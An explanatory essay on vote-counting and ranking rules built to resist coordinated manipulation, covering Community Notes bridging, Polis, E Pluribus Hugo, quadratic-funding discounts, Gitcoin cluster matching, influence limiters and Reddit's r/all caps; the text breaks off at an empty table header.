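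The claim about manipulation relates more to Community Notes, the largest working example of bridging. Twitter, now X, began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users who join the programme write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes. At first a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that outside researchers had found this rule could be vulnerable to coordinated abuse. Any large enough group could satisfy it without agreement from anyone else. Wojcik's team, who worked at Twitter, designed the replacement.

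### How Community Notes scores a note

A rater can mark a note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The algorithm is a form of matrix factorisation, the technique that recommenders use to predict people's tastes from a table of past reactions. It predicts the rating that user *u* would give note *n* as

*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The terms have the following meanings:

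- *μ* is a global baseline, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ, the rater intercept, is this rater's leniency compared with other people's.
- *i*ₙ, the note intercept, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, the rater and note factors, are positions on a single line of viewpoints, with zero in the middle.

The predicted rating includes the product of the rater's factor and the note's factor, so it goes up when the two factors have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs.

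Nobody tells the system which raters are on the left or the right. The software searches for the set of values that best reproduces the ratings people have actually given, by making this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures prediction error. The other two penalize large values, which keeps the model from fitting extreme values to a few ratings. The penalties also decide between explanations that fit the ratings equally well. If everyone who liked a note came from one camp, the note might be helpful to all readers or might just suit that camp. Because intercepts are penalized five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, the model attributes as much approval as it can to viewpoint and raises the note's intercept substantially only when viewpoint can't explain the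 ratings.

Wojcik's team chose this because they thought publishing a poor note was worse than missing a good one. They used only the note intercept to decide what the public sees. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 counts as helpful and appears under the post. At −0.08 or below it counts as not helpful, and anything in between needs more ratings. Community Notes estimates the viewpoint term to exclude it from the score, which is the same for everyone, whereas an ordinary recommender would use that term to show each user what people on their side like.

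The threshold for publishing a note has stayed the same. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which ran the core of X's open-source code, used the same penalties and both original thresholds. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the lower threshold at −0.05 but also gives 0.4 as the score a note needs to appear.

### Four hundred votes against sixty from each side

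Suppose two camps of raters have factors of +1 and −1, and each rater would give an average note 0.4 (the global baseline plus the rater's own leniency). A "Helpful" rating, scored as 1, is then 0.6 higher than expected. This example holds the raters' values fixed to simplify the arithmetic, but the real algorithm estimates raters and notes together.

Note A receives 400 "Helpful" ratings, all from the +1 camp. The model has to explain the extra 0.6 with some combination of the note's intercept and its factor. There are many ways to do this, with different penalties:

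| Explanation of the extra 0.6 | Note intercept | Note factor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful to everyone | 0.60 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Appeals only to this camp | 0 | 0.60 | 0.0108 |
| Cheapest mixture | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.009 |

The model chooses the cheapest mixture, so Note A gets an intercept of 0.10 and stays hidden.

Note B receives 60 "Helpful" ratings from each camp. The factor can't help fit these ratings, because any value that raised the predictions for one camp would lower them for the other by the same amount. The intercept has to account for nearly all of the 0.6, so Note B, with 120 "Helpful" ratings, appears under the post, while Note A, with 400, does not.

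Recruiting more people from the same camp would not help Note A. Its intercept would still be 0.10 with 4,000 ratings, and it would have been almost the same with only five. If the two penalties had been equal, the model would have split the approval evenly and given Note A an intercept of 0.30.

No one in the −1 camp has rated Note A, but the model still predicts that its members would rate it 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0, or "Not Helpful". Predicting opposition without any ratings from a camp is sensible for a note about an election, which people in that camp would probably dislike, but less sensible for a song they haven't heard.

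The same arithmetic makes the bare formula very sensitive to the few people who rate differently from the rest of their camp. If just one member of the −1 camp rated Note A "Helpful", and the raters' own values stayed fixed, the note's intercept would jump to about 0.58. In practice the model would partly adjust its estimate of that rater, but one such rating is still too little evidence to justify publishing a note.

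### What X adds to the formula

Wojcik's team filtered the raters before calculating the final scores. They required at least ten ratings from each rater and five for each note, ran the model once, and gave the notes provisional labels. They then checked how often each person's early ratings matched those labels. They removed anyone who scored below 66%, along with people whose own notes had done badly, and ran the model again on the remaining raters. The filters removed roughly half of both raters and ratings. This keeps out careless raters, but it also means that a rater counts as good partly for agreeing with the result.

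The deployed system has since become more complicated. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to its public documentation, describes a Core model for countries where the programme is well established and an Expansion model for countries where it is new. There are also separate models for some topics. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists further conditions, including a minimum number of net helpful ratings and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A in the example would be right at that limit.

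Some of the additions are based on raters' behaviour. X delays every note by at least 30 minutes, and can extend the delay to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. That prediction depends partly on whether the ratings came in a burst. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) also mentions that X looks for cliques of people who rate together. X evidently does not rely on the bridging formula alone, although bridging was supposed to make this kind of suspicion unnecessary.

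The note intercept still largely determines whether a note is published. When Andreou and Sirivianos estimated intercepts from X's public data, a published note had a higher intercept than a rejected one in 99.3% of possible pairs. The note factor alone could not distinguish published notes from rejected ones.

There is also some evidence that the formula selects notes with wide appeal. In December 2021 Wojcik's team surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who had not taken part in Birdwatch. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen under the old 84% rule. Republicans rated the new algorithm's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three points. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction in agreement was 26%, so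 the 41% figure may overstate the effect. Both surveys tested whether the algorithm finds good notes when raters behave normally, not when a group tries to exploit it.

### Multiplying approval rates in Polis

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, uses bridging without a hidden score for each item. Participants submit short comments and vote on other people's. The software groups participants by their voting patterns and looks for comments that every group supports. Taiwan's government has used it in consultations on digital policy.

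The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the calculation. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a comment, and then multiplies the estimates together:

(*A*₁ + 1) / (*N*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1) / (*N*₂ + 2) × …

Here *A* is the number of people in a group who agreed and *N* is the number who voted. Adding 1 to *A* and 2 to *N* gives a group that hasn't voted an estimate of one half.

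If the two notes from the earlier example were comments in Polis, Note A would score 401/402 × 1/2, or about 0.50, and Note B would again rank higher, with 61/62 × 61/62, or about 0.97. But Polis treats a group that hasn't voted as undecided, whereas the Community Notes formula predicted that the group would object. If 100 people from the other group voted and only ten agreed, Note A's score would fall to about 0.11.

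Multiplication favours moderate support in every group over overwhelming support in only some. With three groups of equal size, a comment that 75% of each group supports scores about 0.42. A comment with 98%, 98% and 35% support scores about 0.34, although slightly more people support it overall. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, presents this as protection against a "tyranny of the majority".

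The size of a group doesn't enter the formula, so even one small, united group can keep a comment from scoring well. An organised minority may therefore be able to block other people's favourites, though it can't push its own to the top. Its ability to block depends on whether the software identifies it as a group. The project warns that the measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

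### Bridging in feeds

Notes and consultation comments are a small part of what people see online. Thorburn and Ovadya wrote for Nieman Lab in 2023 that Facebook and X had already used the core logic of bridging, but not in their main feeds.

Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) describes a June 2025 pilot in which X asked selected Community Notes contributors to rate ordinary posts, including posts that nobody considered misleading. X chose the posts based on early likes. It planned to use the ratings, which are the data a bridging feed would need, to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like. According to Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though it might later use them to draw attention to posts.

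In an independent trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues recruited people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension reordered, removed or added posts before they appeared in each person's feed. The final sample had 9,386 people, randomly assigned to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. The trial ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

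The "Diverse Approval" feed came closest to rewarding agreement across groups. It replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model rated as "valuable, interesting, and engaging" to both an average Republican and an average Democrat. Two other feeds promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also demoted insults and outrage. A fourth showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the last added news from reliable sources.

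Together, the five feeds reduced dislike between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other party narrowed by 1.5 points. That is small, but Stray and colleagues compare it with the gap's long-term growth in the United States of about 0.6 points a year. Changing a whole platform might have a larger effect, because most people look at social media on their phones, where the extension could not change their feeds.

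The results for bridging specifically are weaker. Diverse Approval appeared to reduce dislike, but the effect was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of promoting constructive posts alone. Only two feeds had significant effects individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, and the other added news, which does not reward agreement across groups. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of the news and stereotype feeds.

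The trial partly addresses the worry that platforms would lose too much business. Across all five feeds, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced the time people spent on X.

The trial has almost no bearing on the claim about manipulation, because Diverse Approval relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like and did not count approving votes from members of the two parties. Organised likes therefore could not raise a post's bridging score, but its author might learn to write in a way that the model predicts both parties will like.

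A feed that used real votes to reward agreement across groups would probably favour some subjects over others. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of the notes they classed as about scams, but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Hardly anyone defends a fraudulent cryptocurrency giveaway, so raters on both sides can easily agree. Such a feed might promote posts that bring opponents together, but it would also promote posts they had never disagreed about.

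### Where the groups come from

Any bridging system needs a way to identify people who usually disagree. One early project used Twitter users' own descriptions of themselves as Democrats or Republicans and ranked accounts whose tweets appealed to both. Stray's team used a language model to simulate the average member of each party. Polis sorts participants into separate groups based on their votes. Community Notes also uses votes but places everyone on a continuous line, so its camps are the people on either side of zero.

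The line represents whichever single pattern best explains why raters disagree. The algorithm finds that pattern without X choosing it, and in practice it resembles left and right. Among people with at least 50 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found two distinct camps, with one peak on each side of the centre. Across all 1.07 million raters there was only one peak, because the penalties pull anyone with few ratings towards zero.

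Wojcik's team used a single line because their first dataset was small, and expected to add more dimensions as it grew. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one was still enough, using X's public data from 2026. They fitted the model with different numbers of dimensions and measured how well each version predicted ratings it had not seen:

| Dimensions of viewpoint | Typical prediction error (on a scale of 0 to 1) |
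|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

A second dimension clearly improves the predictions, and a third adds almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine are furthest from the centre on it. To check that it reflects more than a note's subject, they removed both topics, estimated raters' positions from the other eight, and used those positions to predict ratings on the two removed topics. The second dimension again improved the predictions. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove it is the same dimension they had labelled institutional trust.

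A model that places raters only on a political dimension can miss agreement between people who differ in other ways. For example, two people may have the same politics but opposite views about health agencies. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they have agreed despite that difference, but the model treats their votes as coming from people with the same views.

### When a fandom crosses the main divide

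A fandom creates the opposite error. Suppose 1,000 fans of a singer join Community Notes and agree to support a note that defends the singer against criticism. Their politics vary, so about 500 are on each side of the political divide. Their ratings follow the same pattern as those for Note B in the earlier example, so the algorithm gives the note an intercept of about 0.60. That score indicates strong agreement across the divide, even though all the ratings came from fans of the same singer.

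Bridging therefore treats the groups in the song example differently for reasons unrelated to their sincerity. Most votes from 1,000 activists who share a political position add nothing, while the system rewards votes from 1,000 fans across the political spectrum. A promoter who pays 1,000 people could get either result, depending on the political positions of those people.

The fans don't have to be politically balanced, either. The model may know very little about their politics, particularly if they have rated few notes or only notes about music. With the penalties and baseline from the earlier example, a large group that votes together from one side of the line, with nobody opposing it, gives a note an intercept of about

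0.6 / (1 + 5*f*²)

where *f* is the group's distance from the centre. The table applies the 0.40 threshold and the limit of 0.5 on the note's factor, and leaves out X's other checks.

| Raters' distance from the centre | Note intercept | Note factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.67 | Fails both tests |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.62 | Fails on the factor |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | Passes |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | Passes |

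The extra limit catches a moderately partisan group that would otherwise go undetected. Neither test catches a group whose members appear to have no political leaning. Alimohammadi and colleagues estimated that raters on the smaller side of the line were, on average, about 0.52 from the centre in mid-2022, so the formula works well against typical partisans but has much less effect on people it cannot place.

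Opponents can still lower the score by rating the note. If fans of a rival singer also had mixed politics and rated the note "Not Helpful", the viewpoint term could not explain the disagreement, and the intercept would settle near the average of all the ratings minus the 0.4 that these raters would give an average note. With 1,000 fans in favour and 200 rivals against, the average rating is about 0.83, so the intercept would be about 0.43, and the note would pass because its supporters far outnumber its opponents. In this example, a note needs roughly 80% approval when the split has nothing to do with politics, which is close to the 84% rule that Twitter abandoned.

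X's data suggest that opponents often do turn up when the other dimension is important enough. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. The notes that divided people over trust had low intercepts, so the existing formula already held many of them back without explicitly modelling the dispute. A quarrel between two fandoms may attract far fewer outsiders, in which case the side that organises first will face little opposition.

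Adding a dimension for each fandom is unlikely to solve this. Across all of X's ratings, even a third general dimension barely improves the predictions, and a rivalry between two singers would affect only a tiny share of notes. The topic models are more promising. X first assigns posts to a topic by keyword, then trains a classifier to find related posts, and fits a separate version of the formula to the notes on that topic. Alimohammadi and colleagues list a topic called MessiRonaldo, after two footballers whose fans have long argued over who is better. In a model fitted only to those notes, the rivalry could become the main line of disagreement, and a note would then need support from both sets of fans.

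This works only if someone notices the rivalry and sets up a topic for it, and enough people rate the notes. A new fandom would have neither a topic nor enough ratings. X also doesn't apply its usual filter on raters in these models, because there are too few ratings to discard any.

If a music service fitted the same formula to plays, the main division it found among listeners might be by language, generation or genre. It could also be between two large fan clubs, since very active users supply much of the data. A song would then rise by appealing to both clubs, and the service would learn little about the millions of listeners who belong to neither.

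Plays also have no equivalent of a "Not Helpful" rating. A jazz listener who has never played a Korean pop song may dislike it, may not have heard of it, or may have been listening to something else. The service could ask people to rate songs they had been shown, or compare plays only among listeners who had received the same recommendation. Without such information, it could not tell a song that divides listeners from one that most of them have not heard.

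## Counting rules that discount votes cast together

Some counting rules give less weight to extra votes from people who already agree. Like bridging, they rank items without judging motives, but they need only votes in favour. They differ in the evidence they use, which may be the contents of a ballot, a history of shared donations, a rater's past usefulness or the community where a post appeared.

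### E Pluribus Hugo

Members of Worldcon, an annual science fiction convention, vote on the Hugo Awards in two rounds. Until 2016, each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists to pick a winner.

In 2015 two overlapping campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published lists of works, known as slates, for their followers to nominate for the Hugo Awards. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) reports that works on the slates initially took all five places in seven of the 17 categories, although slate voters were a minority. These voters were real people who had paid for their memberships, and the campaigns were public, so a test for deception would have detected little.

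The slates won because everyone else's nominations were scattered. In Quinn and Schneier's illustration, 800 voters spread 2,400 nominations over 20 works, so each work gets between 80 and 160. Another 200 voters all nominate the same five works, which get 200 each and fill the ballot. Many members were unhappy with their choices in 2015, and "No Award" won five categories in the final round.

Quinn and Schneier helped to design a replacement called E Pluribus Hugo, which has governed nominations since 2017. The administrators count as follows:

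1. They give each ballot one point and divide it equally among the works on that ballot that are still in the running.
2. They add up each work's points and pick out the two works with the fewest.
3. They eliminate whichever of those two has fewer nominations.
4. They divide the points again among the remaining works and repeat the process until they have the finalists.

A small election with three places shows the effect. Twelve members of a club support a slate of works A, B and C. Ten of them nominate all three, one nominates A and B, and one nominates only A. Another 24 voters have never met. Nine of them nominate P, eight nominate Q and seven nominate R, and each adds an obscure work that nobody else has chosen. Under the old rule A, B and C would take every place, with 12, 11 and 10 nominations. Under the new one the obscure works go first, and the count continues like this:

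| Work | Nominations | Points once the obscure works are out | Points after C goes | Points after B goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4.83 | 6.5 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 3.83 | 5.5 | – |
| C | 10 | 3.33 | – | – |
| P | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Q | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| R | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

B and C have the fewest points at first, so they face each other and C loses. B then loses to A. In the last comparison Q beats R, leaving A, P and Q as the finalists. The club, with a third of the voters, gets a third of the places. Its members keep their full votes throughout, but their works compete with each other for the same points.

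The rule uses nominations for the final decision because points alone would tempt people to name only one work. Adding a second favourite halves the points a voter gives the first, but takes no nominations away from it. In the Best Novel count reported in LAcon's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar and Astounding Awards* (2026), *Hemlock and Silver* and *Katabasis* at one stage had the two lowest point totals, 71.12 and 69.12. *Hemlock and Silver* was eliminated despite having more points, because it had 111 nominations and *Katabasis* had 124.

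Quinn and Schneier recounted the 2015 ballots under the new rule. The slates would have lost one finalist in six categories and two in two others, leaving at least one non-slate work in every recounted category. In Best Novelette, the slates would still have taken four of the five places. About 29% of the voters in that category mostly followed the slates, but only 24% of the remaining voters had nominated any of the five most popular non-slate works. The rule can give a majority its share of places only if enough of its members nominate the same works.

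The researchers also added an imaginary bloc to the real ballots from 2014. Its members all nominated the same five works. The table shows the share of voters the bloc needed to secure three, four or five finalists.

| Finalists secured | Old rule | E Pluribus Hugo | Proposed stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% | 66% |

When two works on a ballot survive, the stricter version gives each a third of a point instead of half. When three survive, each gets a fifth. The Hugos still split one point equally among a ballot's surviving works. Schneier (2016) told fans in *Analyzing EPH* that the rule they had chosen would reduce a slate's finalists by about one per category and could not save the awards unless more people outside the slates voted.

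The change in 2017 was larger than that. Vox Day, who ran the Rabid Puppies slate, had placed 61 of his picks on the 2016 ballot under the old rule, according to File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022). In 2017 he listed 22 works, usually one per category. Sixteen had enough support to become finalists, and 11 remained after the administrators removed ineligible entries. He said the new rule had made him change his approach. Nicholas Whyte, who administered the awards that year, concluded the rule made it much harder for a slate to place more than one work in a category, but relatively easier for a work to get in if many people nominated nothing else.

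E Pluribus Hugo was only partly responsible for reducing the influence of slates. Worldcon 75's *2017 Hugo report #2* (2017) describes another change that took effect at the same time. It raised the number of finalists to six but still let each member nominate only five works, so a single list of five could no longer fill a category under any counting method.

The rule also depends on each ballot coming from a different person. Locus' *Complete 2024 Hugo Voting* (2024) reports that the administrators disqualified 377 final-round ballots as fraudulent, and dividing points differently would not have identified them.

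### Quadratic funding and the pairwise discount

Quadratic funding is a way to divide a pool of money among projects according to the donations they attract. Like a ranking, it turns many people's actions into a measure of public support. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + …)²

A single donation of $10 produces (√10)² = $10, so the project gets no matching money. Ten donations of $1 produce 10² = $100, made up of $10 from donors and $90 in matching money. Platforms with a fixed matching pool then scale every project's matching money up or down to fit the pool.

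The formula favours broad support to correct for people's tendency to give too little. Someone who donates to free software bears the whole cost of the donation but gets only a small part of the benefit. The matching makes up the difference exactly under standard economic assumptions, including that donors are selfish and act independently.

Two people who cooperate can easily exploit the formula. They set up a fake project, give it $1,000 each and collect $2,000 in matching on top of their own money. Larger donations bring in more matching, and the pair could eventually take nearly all of a fixed pool.

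Real people can have a similar effect without inventing a project. Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding to support open-source software, gives an example in *WTF is Cluster Matching QF*. A company tells four employees to donate to a project that benefits the company. Checks for fake accounts can't catch this, because the employees are four different people.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the formula overpays a project if even one donor gives partly for another person's sake. They also interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that the formula over-rewarded the most popular projects. One manager said that projects with many friends could "slightly farm the mechanism", though those friends might all have been sincere.

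Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a correction in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. He pointed out that the matching is a sum over pairs of donors. Ten people who give $1 each form 45 pairs, and each pair brings in $2, which makes $90. A platform can therefore reduce the amount for particular pairs. Buterin multiplied each pair's matching by

*k* = *M* / (*M* + *T*)

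*T* measures how much the two people have given to the same projects. For each project they share, the platform multiplies the square roots of their two donations, then adds up the results. *M* is a setting that controls how quickly the discount grows. A pair with no projects in common has a *k* of 1, and *k* falls towards zero as their shared giving increases.

Suppose ten donors each give $1 to a software library and $1 to one other project, and *M* is $1. If all ten choose the same second project, *T* is 2 for every pair and *k* is 1/3, so the library gets $30 in matching. If they all choose different second projects, *T* is 1, *k* is 1/2 and the library gets $45. The library's matching falls further as the donors share more projects, to about $8 when each has given $1 to each of the same ten projects.

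The discount also limits how much a group can take. Two people can never bring in more than 2*M* as a pair, however much they give, so a group of ten, which has 45 pairs, can't take more than $90 across all its projects when *M* is $1. Without the discount, only the size of the pool would limit what the group could take.

The formula treats shared giving as a sign of coordination, so large donations raise *T* as well as repeated ones. Two strangers who each give $100 to the same project, and nothing to any other, have a *T* of 100. They look more coordinated than two friends who have each given $1 to the same 50 projects.

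### Cluster matching at Gitcoin

Gitcoin discounted groups of donors. The simplest version grouped people who had supported exactly the same projects and added their donations together before taking a square root. Ten people in a group who gave $1 each therefore counted as one donor of $10, and earned no matching on their own. But a group could avoid the discount by having each member also make small donations to a different set of projects, so Gitcoin replaced this version with one in which people can belong to several groups at once.

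The current method treats each project's donors as a group. Someone who divides their money equally between two projects belongs half to each group. To calculate the matching for a project, the platform considers every pair of groups. It adds up the project's donations from people who are in the first group but not the second, does the same for people in the second but not the first, multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. Each donation counts in proportion to the donor's degree of membership in the group. If either total is zero, the pair adds nothing to the matching.

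The table compares the methods using the ten donors from the previous example. The amounts are the library's matching funds before the platform scales them to fit its pool.

| Method | All ten choose the same second project | All ten choose different second projects |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | $90 | $90 |
| Pairwise discount (*M* = $1) | $30 | $45 |
| Cluster matching | $0 | $45 |

Cluster matching gives the first group nothing because the two projects have exactly the same donors. The library would need donors from outside the group to earn any matching. The second group forms ten separate clusters around its members' other projects, and the library receives credit for bringing them together.

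The result depends on how the platform defines the groups. Gitcoin first looked for signs of membership in public blockchain records, such as attendance at events, but only about 20% of its donors had any, which left donations as the best information available. An earlier formula applied an extra discount to anyone with a connection to the other group in a pair. So many donors had such connections that the formula discounted nearly every donation, and projects received very similar amounts. People at Gitcoin worried that good projects no longer stood out.

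Round managers seem to like the revised method. Miller and colleagues report that 32 of the 38 rounds held since late 2023 used it, alone or combined with the original formula, and that these rounds distributed about $4 million. All eight managers they interviewed thought it distributed money better, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. These findings are good evidence that managers accept the method, but weaker evidence that the money went to better projects, since nobody had an independent measure of quality.

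### Influence that raters have to earn

Unlike Gitcoin, recommenders can often find out later whether a user liked what they recommended. In 2007 Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami used this feedback to design the influence limiter, which gives a rater more weight only if their earlier ratings have improved the predictions for somebody else. They were concerned partly about paid support, such as the high ratings that people could buy at the time for articles on the news site Digg.

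The system in Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* processes ratings in the order they arrive. Each time someone rates an item, it records how far that rating moves the prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the item too, the system checks whether the move made the prediction more or less accurate. Each rater has an allowance equal to the total improvement they have made so far plus a small starting amount. The system limits their next rating so that it can do no more damage than the allowance.

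For example, suppose the system measures error by squaring the difference between its prediction and the truth, and a new rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. The system predicts a 50% chance that a user will like a song, and the rater's approval would normally raise this to 60%. If the user then disliked the song, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.36, and this increase of 0.11 is far more than the allowance. The limiter therefore lets the prediction rise only to about 51%. If the user likes the song, the small improvement roughly doubles the rater's allowance. After four such successes the allowance exceeds 0.11, and the fifth rating can have its full effect.

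Each person earns credit only for how much their own rating changes the prediction, so a group that votes together gains less than its size suggests. If 1,000 fans approve of the same song one after another, the first few approvals may move the prediction a long way, leaving little for the rest to improve.

Resnick and Sami prove a limit on the harm this leaves possible. The designer chooses a number of identities, *n*, and a maximum damage, *c*, and gives every new rater a starting allowance of *c*/*n*. An attacker with up to *n* identities then can't increase the error by more than *c* in total, after subtracting any improvement from their ratings. This holds however many items the attacker rates and however many of the other raters are honest.

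This protection also discards some useful information from honest newcomers. The amount lost from each genuine rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). If *c* is 1, preparing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 doubles this limit. Resnick and Sami also prove that no method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. A system can't distinguish a knowledgeable rater from a lucky guesser until they have rated many items, so it must limit the influence of both, and to resist an attacker with unlimited identities it would have to ignore everyone.

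The guarantee covers the immediate effect of each rating, but not how that rating might distort later predictions. The limiter also needs an outcome to check against. A music service can see whether a listener liked a recommended song, but a chart compiler who counts plays has no later event that shows how popular the song really was.

### Reddit's front page

Reddit tried a simpler discount, based on where people posted. Its r/all page listed the most popular posts from the site's thousands of communities, called subreddits. In 2016 members of r/the_donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, voted for each other's posts so actively that those posts often filled much of the page.

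That June, Reddit changed the ranking to reduce a post's score according to how many posts from the same community were above it in the list. Suppose each post above it took off a further 10%. Five posts from one community with 1,000 points each would then rank as though they had 1,000, 900, 810, 729 and 656. A post from another community with 850 points would come third instead of sixth.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that r/the_donald's behaviour had hastened the change but might not have prompted it. ATTN's *Reddit Attempts to Stop the Trump Meme Brigade* (2016) reports that he accused such communities of trying to dominate the conversation "at the expense of everyone else". Soon after the change, a post from r/the_donald collected more than 8,200 votes in two hours and still reached r/all.

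That October, the process that updated r/all broke and posts from r/the_donald flooded the page, which gave some idea of how much the ranking had been holding back. A Reddit employee, quoted by The Next Web (2016), explained that the community was "incredibly active voting wise". Some members suspected that Reddit had staged the fault to justify banning them. A student column in The Alligator, *How a virtual civil war between Reddit's leaders and The Donald tainted trust*, accused the site of waging a "secret war" on one of its most popular communities. Reddit could reply that the same formula applied to every subreddit, but it had criticised r/the_donald by name when introducing it.

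Reddit's rule assumes that people who post in the same place form a single interest group. That assumption fits a political campaign better than a large photography community, where thousands of strangers may vote independently for different pictures. The photographers would still lose points for appearing too often.

Reddit stopped using one front page for everyone. In December 2025, Huffman wrote that r/popular, the default feed for new users, showed what the site's most active users liked, "which is not the same thing" as what was most popular. In *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, he promised to stop showing it to newcomers and to offer more personal feeds. Reddit closed r/all on 2 April 2026, according to Nerdist's *REDDIT Officially Drops r/all from the Platform* (2026). Capping each community's share had made the list more varied, but the list still reflected the tastes of the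 people who voted most.

### Whether people lose influence for agreeing

Critics object that these rules penalise people for agreeing with each other. A reader of Buterin's proposal asked what would happen if many unconnected people cared about climate change and supported every project addressing it. The formula would treat their shared concern as coordination and reduce their matching.

Buterin conceded that his rule was harder on "genuinely strong preferences" than the original rule. But he thought it was often right to give less to people who already acted together. Close-knit groups can raise money through social pressure, and nations can use taxes, so they need a subsidy less. He added that climate projects might do well under his rule because they attract supporters who otherwise have little in common.

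Other designers argue that the penalty can't depend on why people agree. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) states that natural and planned coordination are mathematically the same, and proposes rewarding diverse support instead of trying to tell the two apart. Gitcoin says it does not want to stop people from cooperating, only to remove the excessive advantage they get from it.

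Buterin's argument about need makes sense for a subsidy but is less convincing for a ranking. Folk music listeners who know each other could organise a concert by themselves, but that doesn't weaken their claim to a place in the chart. A better reason to discount correlated votes in a ranking is that they contain less information about what other people will like.

That defence fails when people agree because they have seen the same good evidence. One of the managers interviewed at Gitcoin said that some donors had watched projects deliver results over several rounds, independently decided to support the same ones, and lost influence under cluster matching as a result. Donors who are good at spotting successful projects will overlap more than donors who choose at random, so the best judges can lose the most influence. The Community Notes formula partly avoids this by estimating a note's general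 helpfulness separately from its appeal to one camp, but neither funding discount makes that separation.

E Pluribus Hugo discounts agreement less. Readers who independently love the same five novels may see some of them eliminated, but once only one is left, each ballot counts in full for that book. A majority may lose very little, since the simulated bloc with 54% of the voters still filled all five places. File 770 defended the rule by arguing that slate voters had paid for their memberships and that stopping their votes from having any effect would be undemocratic.

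## Whether behavioural records can tell sincere coordination from staged coordination

The counting rules at Gitcoin and the Hugo Awards work even if nobody knows why people acted together. A platform that penalises deception needs to know why, as does a streaming service that wants to remove fraudulent streams but keep those from fans. Both start from a log of who did what and when. Researchers can often find coordinated groups in such logs, but they have had much less success working out which groups are staged, meaning that somebody has invented, hired or secretly directed the participants.

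### How detection works

Most methods follow four steps. A researcher chooses an action, such as retweeting a post, and links accounts that repeatedly do it together. The researcher then keeps only the links that seem too strong to be due to chance, and looks for clusters among them.

Cinelli and colleagues listed the posts that each account retweeted during the 2019 UK election campaign, and gave obscure posts more weight than popular ones. Under a common formula, a post retweeted by 50,000 out of 100,000 accounts gets a weight of about 0.7, and one retweeted by only ten gets 9.2. They then gave each pair of accounts a similarity score from 0 to 1. Two accounts that each retweet 20 equally weighted posts, and share ten of them, score 0.5. They kept the 1% of links with the highest scores and treated every account those links connected as coordinated.

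A cut-off like this always flags someone, because there is a top 1% even when everyone acts independently. Researchers also choose very different cut-offs. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) kept only one possible link in 100,000.

To show that a link is too strong for chance, researchers need a model of what chance would produce. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four such models on 26 known influence operations, looking at seven types of action. For each pair of accounts, they calculated how likely it was that two independent users would act so close together in time. They then worked out how often the signal was strong enough for standard methods to detect the operation:

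| What the model attributes to chance | Cases in which detection should be easy |
|---|---|
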